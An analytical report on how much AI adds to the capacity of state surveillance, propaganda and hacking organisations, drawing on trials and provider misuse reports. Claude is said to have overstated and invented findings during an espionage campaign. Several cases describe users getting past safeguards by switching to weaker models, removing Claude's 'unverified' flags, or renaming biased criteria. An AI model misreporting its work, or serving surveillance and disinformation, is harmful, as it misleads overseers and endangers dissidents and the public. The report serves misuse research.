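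In the computer-based trial, novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of the models. An office with practised users might gain more.

The trial of attack plans shows why the comparison matters. Specialists rated 69 per cent of the chemical plans written with the model's help as expert-level, yet the model gave no material uplift for chemical weapons. To count as material, a difference had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan they had already written. Only radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon, which was testing an unreleased model, then added safeguards and found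 that the model no longer crossed the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are predictions of success.

In the hacking trial, almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The AI refused some requests from half of the people who had it, so the trial may understate how much an equally capable model that never refuses could help.

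The participants had used chatbots from 2025, and these results dated quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and very little supervision. Participants in the original trial had been given eight hours. The retest involved no sample of human users and no active defenders, but it suggests that a novice's uplift on these tasks went from doubtful to almost total in less than a year. Anyone quoting an uplift figure should therefore say which models it applies to.

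GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that long, rigorous studies don't fit companies' release schedules. It recommends a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months.

### Costs and risk models

An actor can also benefit from AI without succeeding more often. In an experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written either by people or by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. A propagandist who switched to AI would get slightly worse letters but could send far more of them with the same staff.

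Researchers can estimate these savings by dividing an operation into stages and comparing the time, money and skill each stage takes with and without AI. The stages that previously delayed or stopped actors matter most. An actor saves little if AI removes a stage that took few resources, but many more actors may be able to finish if AI gets them past a stage that once needed a rare specialist. For influence operations, the savings also depend on how much of the model's output is usable and how likely it is to expose the propagandists. Musser included both factors in a 2023 cost model that Goldstein and Sastry cite.

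Risk models go a step further and combine these effects in one estimate:

expected damage in a year = number of actors × attempts by each × share that succeed × damage per success

Some invented figures for a kind of cyberattack show how this works:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts by each actor in a year | 12 | 18 | × 1.5 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 6% | × 1.2 |
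| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | none |
| Expected damage in a year | $600,000 | $1,620,000 | × 2.7 |

Damage nearly triples even though none of the three factors rises by more than half. A trial that compared success rates would measure only the smallest change, a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, and would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. It would miss the changes in how many people try and what they attempt, because the researchers decide the first and usually the second.

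This approach comes closest to Baker's on the number of attempts. An organisation that gains staff-equivalents can try more often, even if each attempt is no better than before. The number of actors includes newcomers who could not have tried without AI, whom Baker left out.

The drawback is that most of the inputs are experts' guesses, and experts can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish, but AI made no detectable difference to the success rate. Errors also multiply in this formula. If each of the four inputs were twice as high as it should be, the damage estimate would be 16 times what it should be.

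### The ladder and the gate

The same model can make much more difference to one actor than to another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, equipment, staff, legal authority and an audience. Most actors already have some rungs, and AI can add others by supplying information, translating, writing code or working out why something failed.

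AI can give a novice more uplift than a state, yet the state's smaller uplift can be more dangerous. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, may learn a lot from a chatbot but still be far from making one, because that also takes materials and a laboratory. A state laboratory already has these. It may learn much less from the model, but what it learns could be all it was missing.

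The Chinese police already had staff, fake accounts and power over dissidents' relatives. They may have been short of people who wrote natural Japanese, since they had to correct an awkward hashtag. A trial of ordinary users would be a poor way to measure how much filling that one gap helped the police.

The ladder suits weapons better than harassment. A half-finished bomb cannot explode, so it makes sense to ask how far an actor is from finishing. Harassment has no such threshold, because an office with ten more operators can threaten more people. In cases like this, investigators need to know how much more an office can do, which is closer to Baker's question than to the ladder's measure of progress.

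### How AI companies use uplift

AI companies already use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that almost all concerned the help a model could give. Amazon's threshold, for instance, was material uplift that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. OpenAI's included removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Companies also set thresholds for attacks a model could carry out by itself.

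These thresholds grade the model rather than the adversary, so a model has the same grade whether a criminal or an intelligence service uses it. A misuse report therefore could not use the grade to show which of its cases was worse. Using a model to edit a police force's monthly reports would not count toward any of the cyber thresholds, however many officers it freed for other work.

Company thresholds also focus on less skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum observed that companies generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft was a partial exception, since its highest level included helping such attackers develop new strategies against well-defended targets. The Forum also left open how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one powerful actor.

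### Anthropic's definition

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to apply uplift to adversaries. In the hacking section of its report, it defined uplift as the "AI capability boost", or how much more harm was caused with AI than without. A gain in capability is different from an increase in harm. The Yemeni rocket developers apparently gained capability from Claude, but they are not known to have harmed anyone with it. Conversely, if a foreign minister happens to share a propaganda network's AI-written post, the network may do far more harm than usual without becoming more capable.

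Most researchers use the word for a change in what people can do, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Some also use it as an informal label for the studies. The guidelines avoid that label as a main term because it does not specify a study's design, the quantity it estimated, or the direction of the effect.

Anthropic looks at three aspects of uplift: speed, scale and depth. It does not define depth, which seems to mean how far attackers get into a target and how much expert knowledge they can draw on. Assessing any of the three requires a comparison with what attackers could do without AI. In one case, a criminal went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, but Anthropic does not estimate how long the same person would have taken without AI. It offers a more general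 comparison, writing that campaigns like those in its report would have needed "many skilled operators" only a year earlier. This is a rough estimate of the equivalent staff, but it does not include a number.

None of the three aspects covers whether the gain lasts. An attacker who works faster only while Claude is available could receive the same assessment as one who still has working tools after the ban. Baker's measure would distinguish between them.

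Anthropic estimated uplift in only one of its five biology cases. In May 2026 it found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only two of its weakest models because safeguards blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

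"Clerical" doesn't describe designing studies well. The researcher also had Claude help interpret experiments and decide which ones to prioritise, which is a large part of a scientist's job. The low estimate rests mainly on the finding that neither model can do expert-level biology. That is a reasonable basis, but it concerns the models' general abilities, and nobody compared the researcher's progress with and without them. Anthropic adds that its stronger models would have helped much more, but this doesn't show how much the researcher gained over using no AI.

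Even purely clerical help can save a lot of time. In another of the biology cases, a user had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic did not estimate the uplift. The scientist may have been able to write all of it without Claude, but that would probably have taken days or weeks. A trial that tested only whether people could do something they could not do before would record no uplift here.

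### Individuals in trials, organisations in practice

Nearly all the trial evidence concerns individuals doing set tasks for a few hours or weeks, whereas Baker wrote about organisations that operate for years. The laboratory trial blocked email and messaging so participants could not get help from others. Most of the attack plans were for an imaginary lone attacker with $7,500. In an organisation, one skilled person can work out how to get good results from a model and pass the instructions on to 300 colleagues. Managers can also reassign people whose work the model now does.

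Trials could therefore greatly underestimate what an organisation gains. They could also overestimate it, because participants don't have old habits or rival departments getting in the way. GovAI says that researchers don't yet know whether trials exaggerate or understate the real effects of AI in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, notes that uplift "at the group or institutional levels" needs separate attention.

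The closest thing to a large comparison of groups comes from a three-day hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The RAND trial hinted at the opposite for individuals. But the teams probably chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways, and three days is still a very short time for an organisation.

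The best reply is that measuring capacity also requires a comparison with the same organisation without AI, because that is how the number of staff-equivalents AI adds is defined. The calculation for the unit of 300 operators used an invented figure for the share of time that AI saved on monitoring, translation and reports. Trials could supply a real one, since individuals do much of that work alone at a computer. An investigator who dismisses trials because they test individuals will usually have to guess the figure.

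Researchers could also design trials for organisations. CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Researchers cannot randomly assign tools to half of China's provincial police forces, but a legitimate business with many offices, such as a translation or media-monitoring company, could introduce a model in some offices months before others. Researchers could then see whether output rose, whether staff moved to other work, and whether the gains survived when experienced people left.

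This reply, however, justifies only measuring the difference AI makes, not ignoring everything else. A police force that gained nothing from AI would score zero on this view, no matter how many dissidents it went on to threaten. Someone deciding how to regulate AI might accept that score, but a dissident deciding whether to speak in public could not, because the police would still be a threat.

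## Does AI in fact supply staff and routine?

Trials can compare people who have AI with people who don't, but no trial has followed a police force or a propaganda office. Misuse reports and leaked documents describe such organisations, but usually without a comparison case. These sources are good evidence that AI now does work that organisations used to give to staff, and that some offices have made its use part of their daily procedure, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people the same work would have taken without AI.

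### Staff

In four cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Claude as a substitute for people the organisation would otherwise have needed:

| Case | Who used Claude | What Claude stood in for, in Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious-affairs desk | One operator | A team of analysts |
| Surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service | One consultant | The main engineering workforce |
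| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Three accounts | "a fully staffed program office" |
| Chinese attempt to recruit informants in Syria | An operator with no Arabic | An interpreter and specialist staff |

The religious-affairs desk compiled files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists, and people connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Its operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in templates covering each target's dealings with China, any scandals, and a "grab handle", party jargon for leverage officials could use.

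In its summary of surveillance trends, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study doesn't support this, since it gives no earlier headcount and no monthly total. It describes one operator doing a team's work, which doesn't show that an office had cut its teams. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence, but there is also reason to doubt the monthly figure. Two thousand investigations a month would be about 90 per working day. If one person ran the desk, that would leave about five minutes for each, hardly enough to read a file, let alone check it.

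The Malian case is better evidence that AI can add capacity. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that collects calls, text messages and call records from all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice on a different SIM card, and it writes a dossier on any phone number an intelligence officer enters. The system can reach about 25 million SIM cards, though that figure does not show how many people have been investigated. Anthropic does not estimate how many engineers the consultant would otherwise have needed, but one person would have struggled to write software on this scale without AI.

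Lakana 360 replaces two kinds of labour. Claude did the engineering, most of which the agency needed only once, and a model on the agency's own computers does the continuing work of writing dossiers. Banning the consultant therefore stopped further development but left the platform running. The software also lacks a check that a clerk might have provided by asking to see a court order. Malian law requires one before anyone discloses certain records, but the consultant had that requirement removed from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

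The three Iranian bodies were a government agency for cultural relations abroad, a propaganda office run from a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They had Claude write doctrine manuals, campaign plans, sets of fake personas and lists of targets. The documents for the cultural agency included a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Much of this is government paperwork that officials could presumably have written themselves, but more slowly. The Mashhad office still relied on dozens of activists in several provinces to turn the security services' public reports into posts. Plans are also easier to produce than the programmes they describe, and although the bodies hoped to work in 20 languages, Anthropic saw material in six.

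In the Syrian case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government spent several days trying to recruit people who might have access to Uyghurs serving in the new Syrian army, and offered to pay for information. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and checked the messages for mistakes in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. It is fairly clear that without Claude, the operator would have needed someone who knew the dialect and some military vocabulary. That is only one or two people, but an operation can fail without them. Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted the offer.

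Investigators can use the volume of AI output to estimate how many staff it stands in for only when the AI and the staff do much the same work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 American election, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about 2.5 per person. By this ratio, each batch of 50 tweets that the person in Kenya had Claude write would be a week's work for 20 people. The comparison is unfair because the Russian team also made memes, wrote blogs and ran Facebook groups under false identities.

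### Routine

AI providers can observe routine more easily than staffing because users paste their templates and instructions into the model. But a written procedure counts as routine only if it is used, preferably by more than one person.

A local Chinese state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents and civil society groups, in the government's standard format. It also asked Claude for practical details of events abroad, such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau then wrote a manual on its method, which Anthropic says was for the rest of the bureau. The manual included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. An officer who had never used a language model could presumably have used the manual to produce a similar briefing, but Anthropic offers no evidence that anyone did. The daily briefings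 are better evidence of routine, although one person may have produced them all.

Two other Chinese operations followed a similar schedule. A city's cyber police unit had Claude search a government surveillance database and prepare daily reports for supervisors on politically sensitive incidents. A contractor used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrite them in approved language, for example by changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". Anthropic believes with medium confidence that the contractor was working for government clients.

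Anthropic takes the contractor's daily volume as a sign of bureaucratic work. But an analyst could read 30 articles in a day without AI, so AI may have saved no more than one or two people's time. The contractor's manual is stronger evidence because the contractor kept track of its successive versions, which people rarely do for a task they expect to finish soon.

The clearest example of a routine shared between people comes from the Iranian exile operation that impersonated an activist. At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media outlets. They used a shared AI agent whose memory files contained approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One person loaded the movement's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, and the agent could keep producing content without someone directing each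 session. A newcomer could take over a workspace with most of the instructions already in it. Managers still reviewed the work, and a committee approved it.

A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help manage staff at Radio Lengo Songo, the station in the Central African Republic that carried Russian propaganda. Claude wrote job descriptions, a scoring system for articles, a three-strikes procedure for dismissing people, and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

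These documents are strong evidence of a standing programme, because a one-off campaign would not need a dismissal procedure. They also show that the station still depended on people. Claude did the work of a personnel department, which made it easier to replace one employee with another.

The number of people an organisation has profiled is weak evidence of what AI added. An Iranian security organisation claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in a year, or about 18 a day, but Anthropic does not say how many of the profiles involved Claude. The organisation already had seven departments, offices across the provinces and a case-management system called Arman, where each person's file had space for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action".

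Staff at this organisation used Claude to build a new interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which they picked out 39 opposition accounts. A provincial unit in the city of Qom, which shared no code or staff with them, also used Claude to build software that fed into Arman. Both units were improving an existing routine. The gain may still be considerable, since clumsy software can waste a lot of time in an office that opens 18 files a day, but the 6,388 profiles don't measure that gain because they reflect the organisation's own capacity.

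### Scheduled agents and the November 2025 espionage case

AI can also let an organisation watch more places at once. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha, ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to download material from websites, including public pages of the US military and government. A separate process summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a portal. Collection continued while the operators were away, and saved records let them resume other work where they had left off.

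Counting the thirteen agents as thirteen employees would overstate what AI added, because ordinary software has copied web pages on a schedule for decades. AI's main contribution was probably reading and ranking the pages. Anthropic does not report whether anyone used the digests. At least two of the operators were undergraduates, and a programme that depends on students may end when they graduate, even if it runs on a regular schedule.

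The best-known evidence on scale is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

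This percentage leaves out some of the labour. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people built it. Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved.

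Klein guessed that the campaign would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". Anthropic has not published how many people took part, so the difference is unknown. The guess may also depend on the percentage, because if people did a tenth of the work, the total was ten times what they could have done alone.

There are also signs of a larger organisation behind the campaign. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. After breaking in, they apparently passed their access to other teams. Claude's automatic notes made these handovers easier. This gain in routine would not be reflected in a count of successful intrusions.

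Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack, and that the techniques were all off the shelf. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint about indicators. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

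Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Anthropic has since published indicators for many of the cases in its September 2026 report, which partly answers Beaumont. Jen Easterly, former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised a harder objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Outsiders also did not know how often people had to step in. Without those details, they cannot convert the figure of 80 to 90 per cent into a number of staff.

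Smaller groups had adopted similar methods within a year. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations connected with European politics and gained access to at least 14 of them. The activist also built a searchable database that combined stolen records with tens of millions of rows of leaked personal data. This case is stronger evidence that AI saved labour than the espionage campaign is, because Anthropic identified only one person behind it and no larger organisation that could have supplied hidden help. But it was still one person's project rather than a standing programme, even if it was as large as one.

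### A propaganda site before and after AI

Independent researchers have measured one organisation's output before and after it adopted AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word from other sites, particularly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant.

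The researchers dated the change to 20 September. From that day the wording no longer matched other sites, and one article included a note that GPT-3 had generated it. They collected 22,889 articles published from April to November 2023, before the BBC exposed the operation in December.

DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI. Its output had fallen in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. If the same people were working the same hours, each article would have taken about 58 per cent less time. But the researchers had no information about staff or costs, and they could not rule out other changes inside the operation, such as hiring at around the same time.

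The work also changed from copying articles, which takes very little labour, to rewriting them to suit a political line, which used to take a writer. The increase in output could therefore understate what AI contributed. But nobody knows whether the operation would have paid writers to do this without AI.

The site's range of subjects widened too. A statistical measure of the variety of topics within each article rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Before AI, the operators had relied on a few highly partisan sites whose articles already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could take stories from Fox News, or translate them from Russian state media, and have the model add the slant. The model also scored articles for importance, and the operators probably used the scores to decide what to publish. Even after allowing for news about Ukraine and Israel, the researchers found that coverage of guns and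 crime had increased, but they could not tell whether anyone had intended this.

To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults about ten articles on the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators seem to have increased their output without making it less convincing to readers, though the survey could not show whether more people read it.

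Some articles were published with the model's notes to the user still in them, including reminders that the text favoured Republicans. Apparently nobody had read them before publication. AI had taken over the writing and some of the selection, but the operators had not used the time saved for editing. The method was also easy to repeat. Within months of the BBC's report, several new sites that worked the same way were posing as news outlets in other American cities.

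### Headcounts in leaked documents

Leaked documents from influence companies can provide the headcounts that AI providers lack. In August 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers uncovered internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells AI systems for surveillance and propaganda. They later released an archive, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*. An institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. According to Defense One (2025), GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but there is no public confirmation that the Chinese government controls it directly.

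*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026) argues that AI can now profile individuals at scale using data that once needed "armies of human analysts". Yet GoLaxy, which builds such systems, had nearly 1,000 employees, according to The Record. Many of them may be engineers or salespeople, so this doesn't contradict Benson, but some of the labour may have moved from the police offices that use the systems to GoLaxy. If so, an investigator who counted only a customer's staff would overestimate how much labour AI saves.

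The Social Design Agency is a Russian firm that the Russian president's office directs and Western governments have sanctioned. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) lists "ideologists", a "bot farm operator" and eight "commentators" among its staff. The firm set quotas for its projects. One project aimed at Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. Euromaidan Press reports that another 24 people monitored over 1,000 opinion leaders every day in six languages.

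The firm claimed to have posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Eight commentators would each have had to post about 35,000 comments a day to reach that total, so either software posted nearly all of them or the firm made up the number. Neither possibility requires a language model, because simple programs can post the same comment thousands of times. Some of the leaked instructions look like prompts, including one for a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman who wants to cut military aid to Ukraine and Israel. But a manager could give a human writer the same instruction, and Laine and Morozova do not say that the firm used a model for this.

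The firm's boasts call for particular caution. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, used over 3,000 of its leaked documents to assess its capabilities and concluded that people had overestimated the effect of its best-known campaign. The firm's job titles and quotas are more useful for estimating capacity than the totals it reports, because managers need accurate staff records more than accurate claims about their success.

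A later leak shows the firm turning to AI. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes the firm's plans for 2026. They included an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" on Germany, which already contained over 200,000 pages, and a project called "AI News" that was to make hundreds of videos for French audiences. The firm also planned a database to monitor nearly 10,000 social media accounts of opinion leaders, which would take up to 240 people at the earlier ratio of staff to opinion leaders. It is unclear from the leaked plan whether AI would run this database, but the firm is very unlikely to have planned to hire ten times as many monitors.

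In May 2026, the month of the leak, Britain sanctioned 49 people working for the firm, including writers, translators and video makers. Language models and video generators should be able to take over these jobs first. The firm evidently still thought it worth employing people to do them, although nobody outside it knows whether it employed more or fewer than before.

### Why the staff are still there

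The organisations that use AI most show no sign of getting smaller, as they would if it simply replaced staff. The only suggestion otherwise is Anthropic's unsupported remark about the religious-affairs office. The Chinese official who used ChatGPT counted 300 operators in a single province when the operators' teams were already trying out language models.

An office can gain a lot from AI without cutting staff. It can use the time it saves to do more work, and few managers in a security service would offer to cut their own budgets. Some of the work also has to be done in person, although AI might help to plan or publicise it. In September 2025, for example, six people travelled to Paris to leave pigs' heads outside mosques, in an operation that the Social Design Agency's leaked files describe in detail.

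The growth may also come from new organisations. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-research company Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. If so, the total capacity available to governments could rise even if every existing office stayed the same size, and an investigator studying one office at a time would miss the increase.

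Another explanation is that most organisations had only begun to use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. OpenAI repeatedly found people adding AI to their existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. One Chinese-speaking hacking group mainly sought "incremental efficiency" in tasks such as writing deceptive emails. Accounts linked to Chinese government bodies had asked for help with proposals for large monitoring systems, but OpenAI thought these uses were "individual rather than institutional".

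Chinese offices may have moved from individual experiments to official procedures within about a year. The security bureau's manual is plainly institutional, and Anthropic disrupted the operations in its report between December 2025 and August 2026. But the two companies have different users, and Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, so an office that tried Claude for a month and went back to its old methods would not have appeared in the report.

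This selection makes it hard to tell what AI usually does for the organisations that misuse it, because no provider has published a random sample of them. It matters less for establishing what AI can do, since one platform in Mali is enough to show that a consultant with a language model can equip a national intelligence service.

Of the three parts of Baker's idea, routine has the strongest support. Manuals, templates and daily schedules pass through the model, so a provider can see them without relying on an organisation's claims. The evidence on scale is mixed, since an investigator can count scheduled agents but usually has to rely on the organisation's own figure for how many people it has profiled. Staffing has the weakest support. In nearly every case, the number of people needed without AI is either missing or a guess by the company that makes the model. For the Chinese security bureau,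 an investigator could fairly record that AI now helps to write the daily briefing, but not how many analysts this saves.

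## Does added capacity turn into harm?

Baker's measure might show that AI has given an office the equivalent of 100 more staff. That would be a useful warning only if organisations with more capacity go on to do more harm, and the campaign against Takaichi suggests that they may not. Whether they do depends largely on what the work requires besides labour. A propagandist also needs an audience, which a fraudster can do without because a reply from one person can be enough to cause harm.

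### Thousands of articles, few readers

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, shows that a large output can have little effect. It registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Claude then wrote articles in a fixed format so that the agency's software could publish them automatically under the names of invented journalists. The agency's clients had differing politics, and it sometimes had Claude rewrite one story with opposite ideological slants for different readers. The network published at least 8,913 articles, about 127 per site, but Anthropic found little sign that real people responded to most of them.

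Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience, though the sites had been running for at least four months. That is plenty of time for a news story to spread, but it may be too short for a new site to climb the search rankings, as the agency intended. The sites might have gained readers eventually, but AI had produced articles much faster than it had attracted readers.

OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single Russian prompt. These posts are a fairer test of what an audience contributes, because the same model wrote them all in one answer. The most viewed post had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed, and its account had more than 700 times as many followers as the other post's account. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' popularity was probably one of the main causes, and that AI-written content did not decide the result on its own. Six posts are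 too few to show how closely views follow follower counts in general.

Chance also affects how many people a post reaches. Stop News, a Russian operation, had a YouTube channel and a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers each. One of its videos drew 63,300 views and another drew 87, according to OpenAI. Such variation gives propagandists a reason to keep posting. If each post has the same small chance of success, an office that uses AI to post 43 per cent more, as the imaginary unit of 300 operators could, should have about 43 per cent more successes. The Chinese user's record of 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 of which drew much response, would fit that pattern.

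The odds that an article will reach a wider public can be very poor. If each of the French network's articles had had an independent one-in-3,000 chance, there would have been about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would succeed, but Anthropic found none that did. However, some of the articles were nearly identical, so their chances were not independent, and Anthropic may have missed one that succeeded. Even content that reaches a wider public may achieve little. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the Stop News videos or that the press had cited them.

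Stop News also shows how investigators can mistake an operation's connections for an audience. OpenAI first placed it in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

### The scarcest input

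A bakery with flour for 100 loaves cannot bake 200 by hiring a second baker. In any process that needs several inputs at once, the scarcest one sets the limit, and adding more of the others makes no difference. For an influence operation, a simplified version is:

posts people see = the smaller of (posts the operators can produce, posts their audience will look at)

If a unit produces 1,000 posts a day for followers who look at only 50, using AI to raise its output by 43 per cent, to 1,430 posts, would not increase the number they see. If the unit could produce only 30 posts a day for the same followers, the same increase would take it to about 43, and they would see all of them.

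An investigator needs to know what an organisation was short of before it adopted AI. A broadcaster with millions of viewers but only two translators has much more to gain from a language model than an agency with 70 websites but no readers.

### Newsrooms that already had an audience

Russian state media more closely resemble the broadcaster. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for these outlets. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for the outlet's Telegram channel and for the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then carried the same stories, which made them look independently confirmed. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, this user also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu.

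A contractor used Claude to write articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts, some of which went on air. In one of these cases, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. A human sub-editor might have complied, but could also have refused or told someone.

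In all four cases, Claude was used as an extra sub-editor in an existing newsroom. Anthropic believes this let one employee produce far more than they could have alone. Across all its influence cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

But most of that reach existed before AI. A television channel can fill its 24 hours of daily airtime without a language model, so using one for sub-editing may save money without adding viewers. The extra labour matters more when it helps an outlet reach a new audience, as the Spanish articles might. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, so how much AI added to their influence is unknown.

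### "Dark Clark"

The operation with the highest Breakout grade in OpenAI's reports, a Russian campaign, made little use of AI to write propaganda. The campaign prompted Bolivia's government to deny that it would cut off La Paz's water supply. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described it under the name "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran a think tank called the Social Research Center.

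The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Under Clark's name, the operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research by the apparently unwitting employees.

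The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). However, Antoniuk reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked papers and to script fake recordings, and that part of this material appeared on the internet. Some of the campaign's false claims spread so far that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

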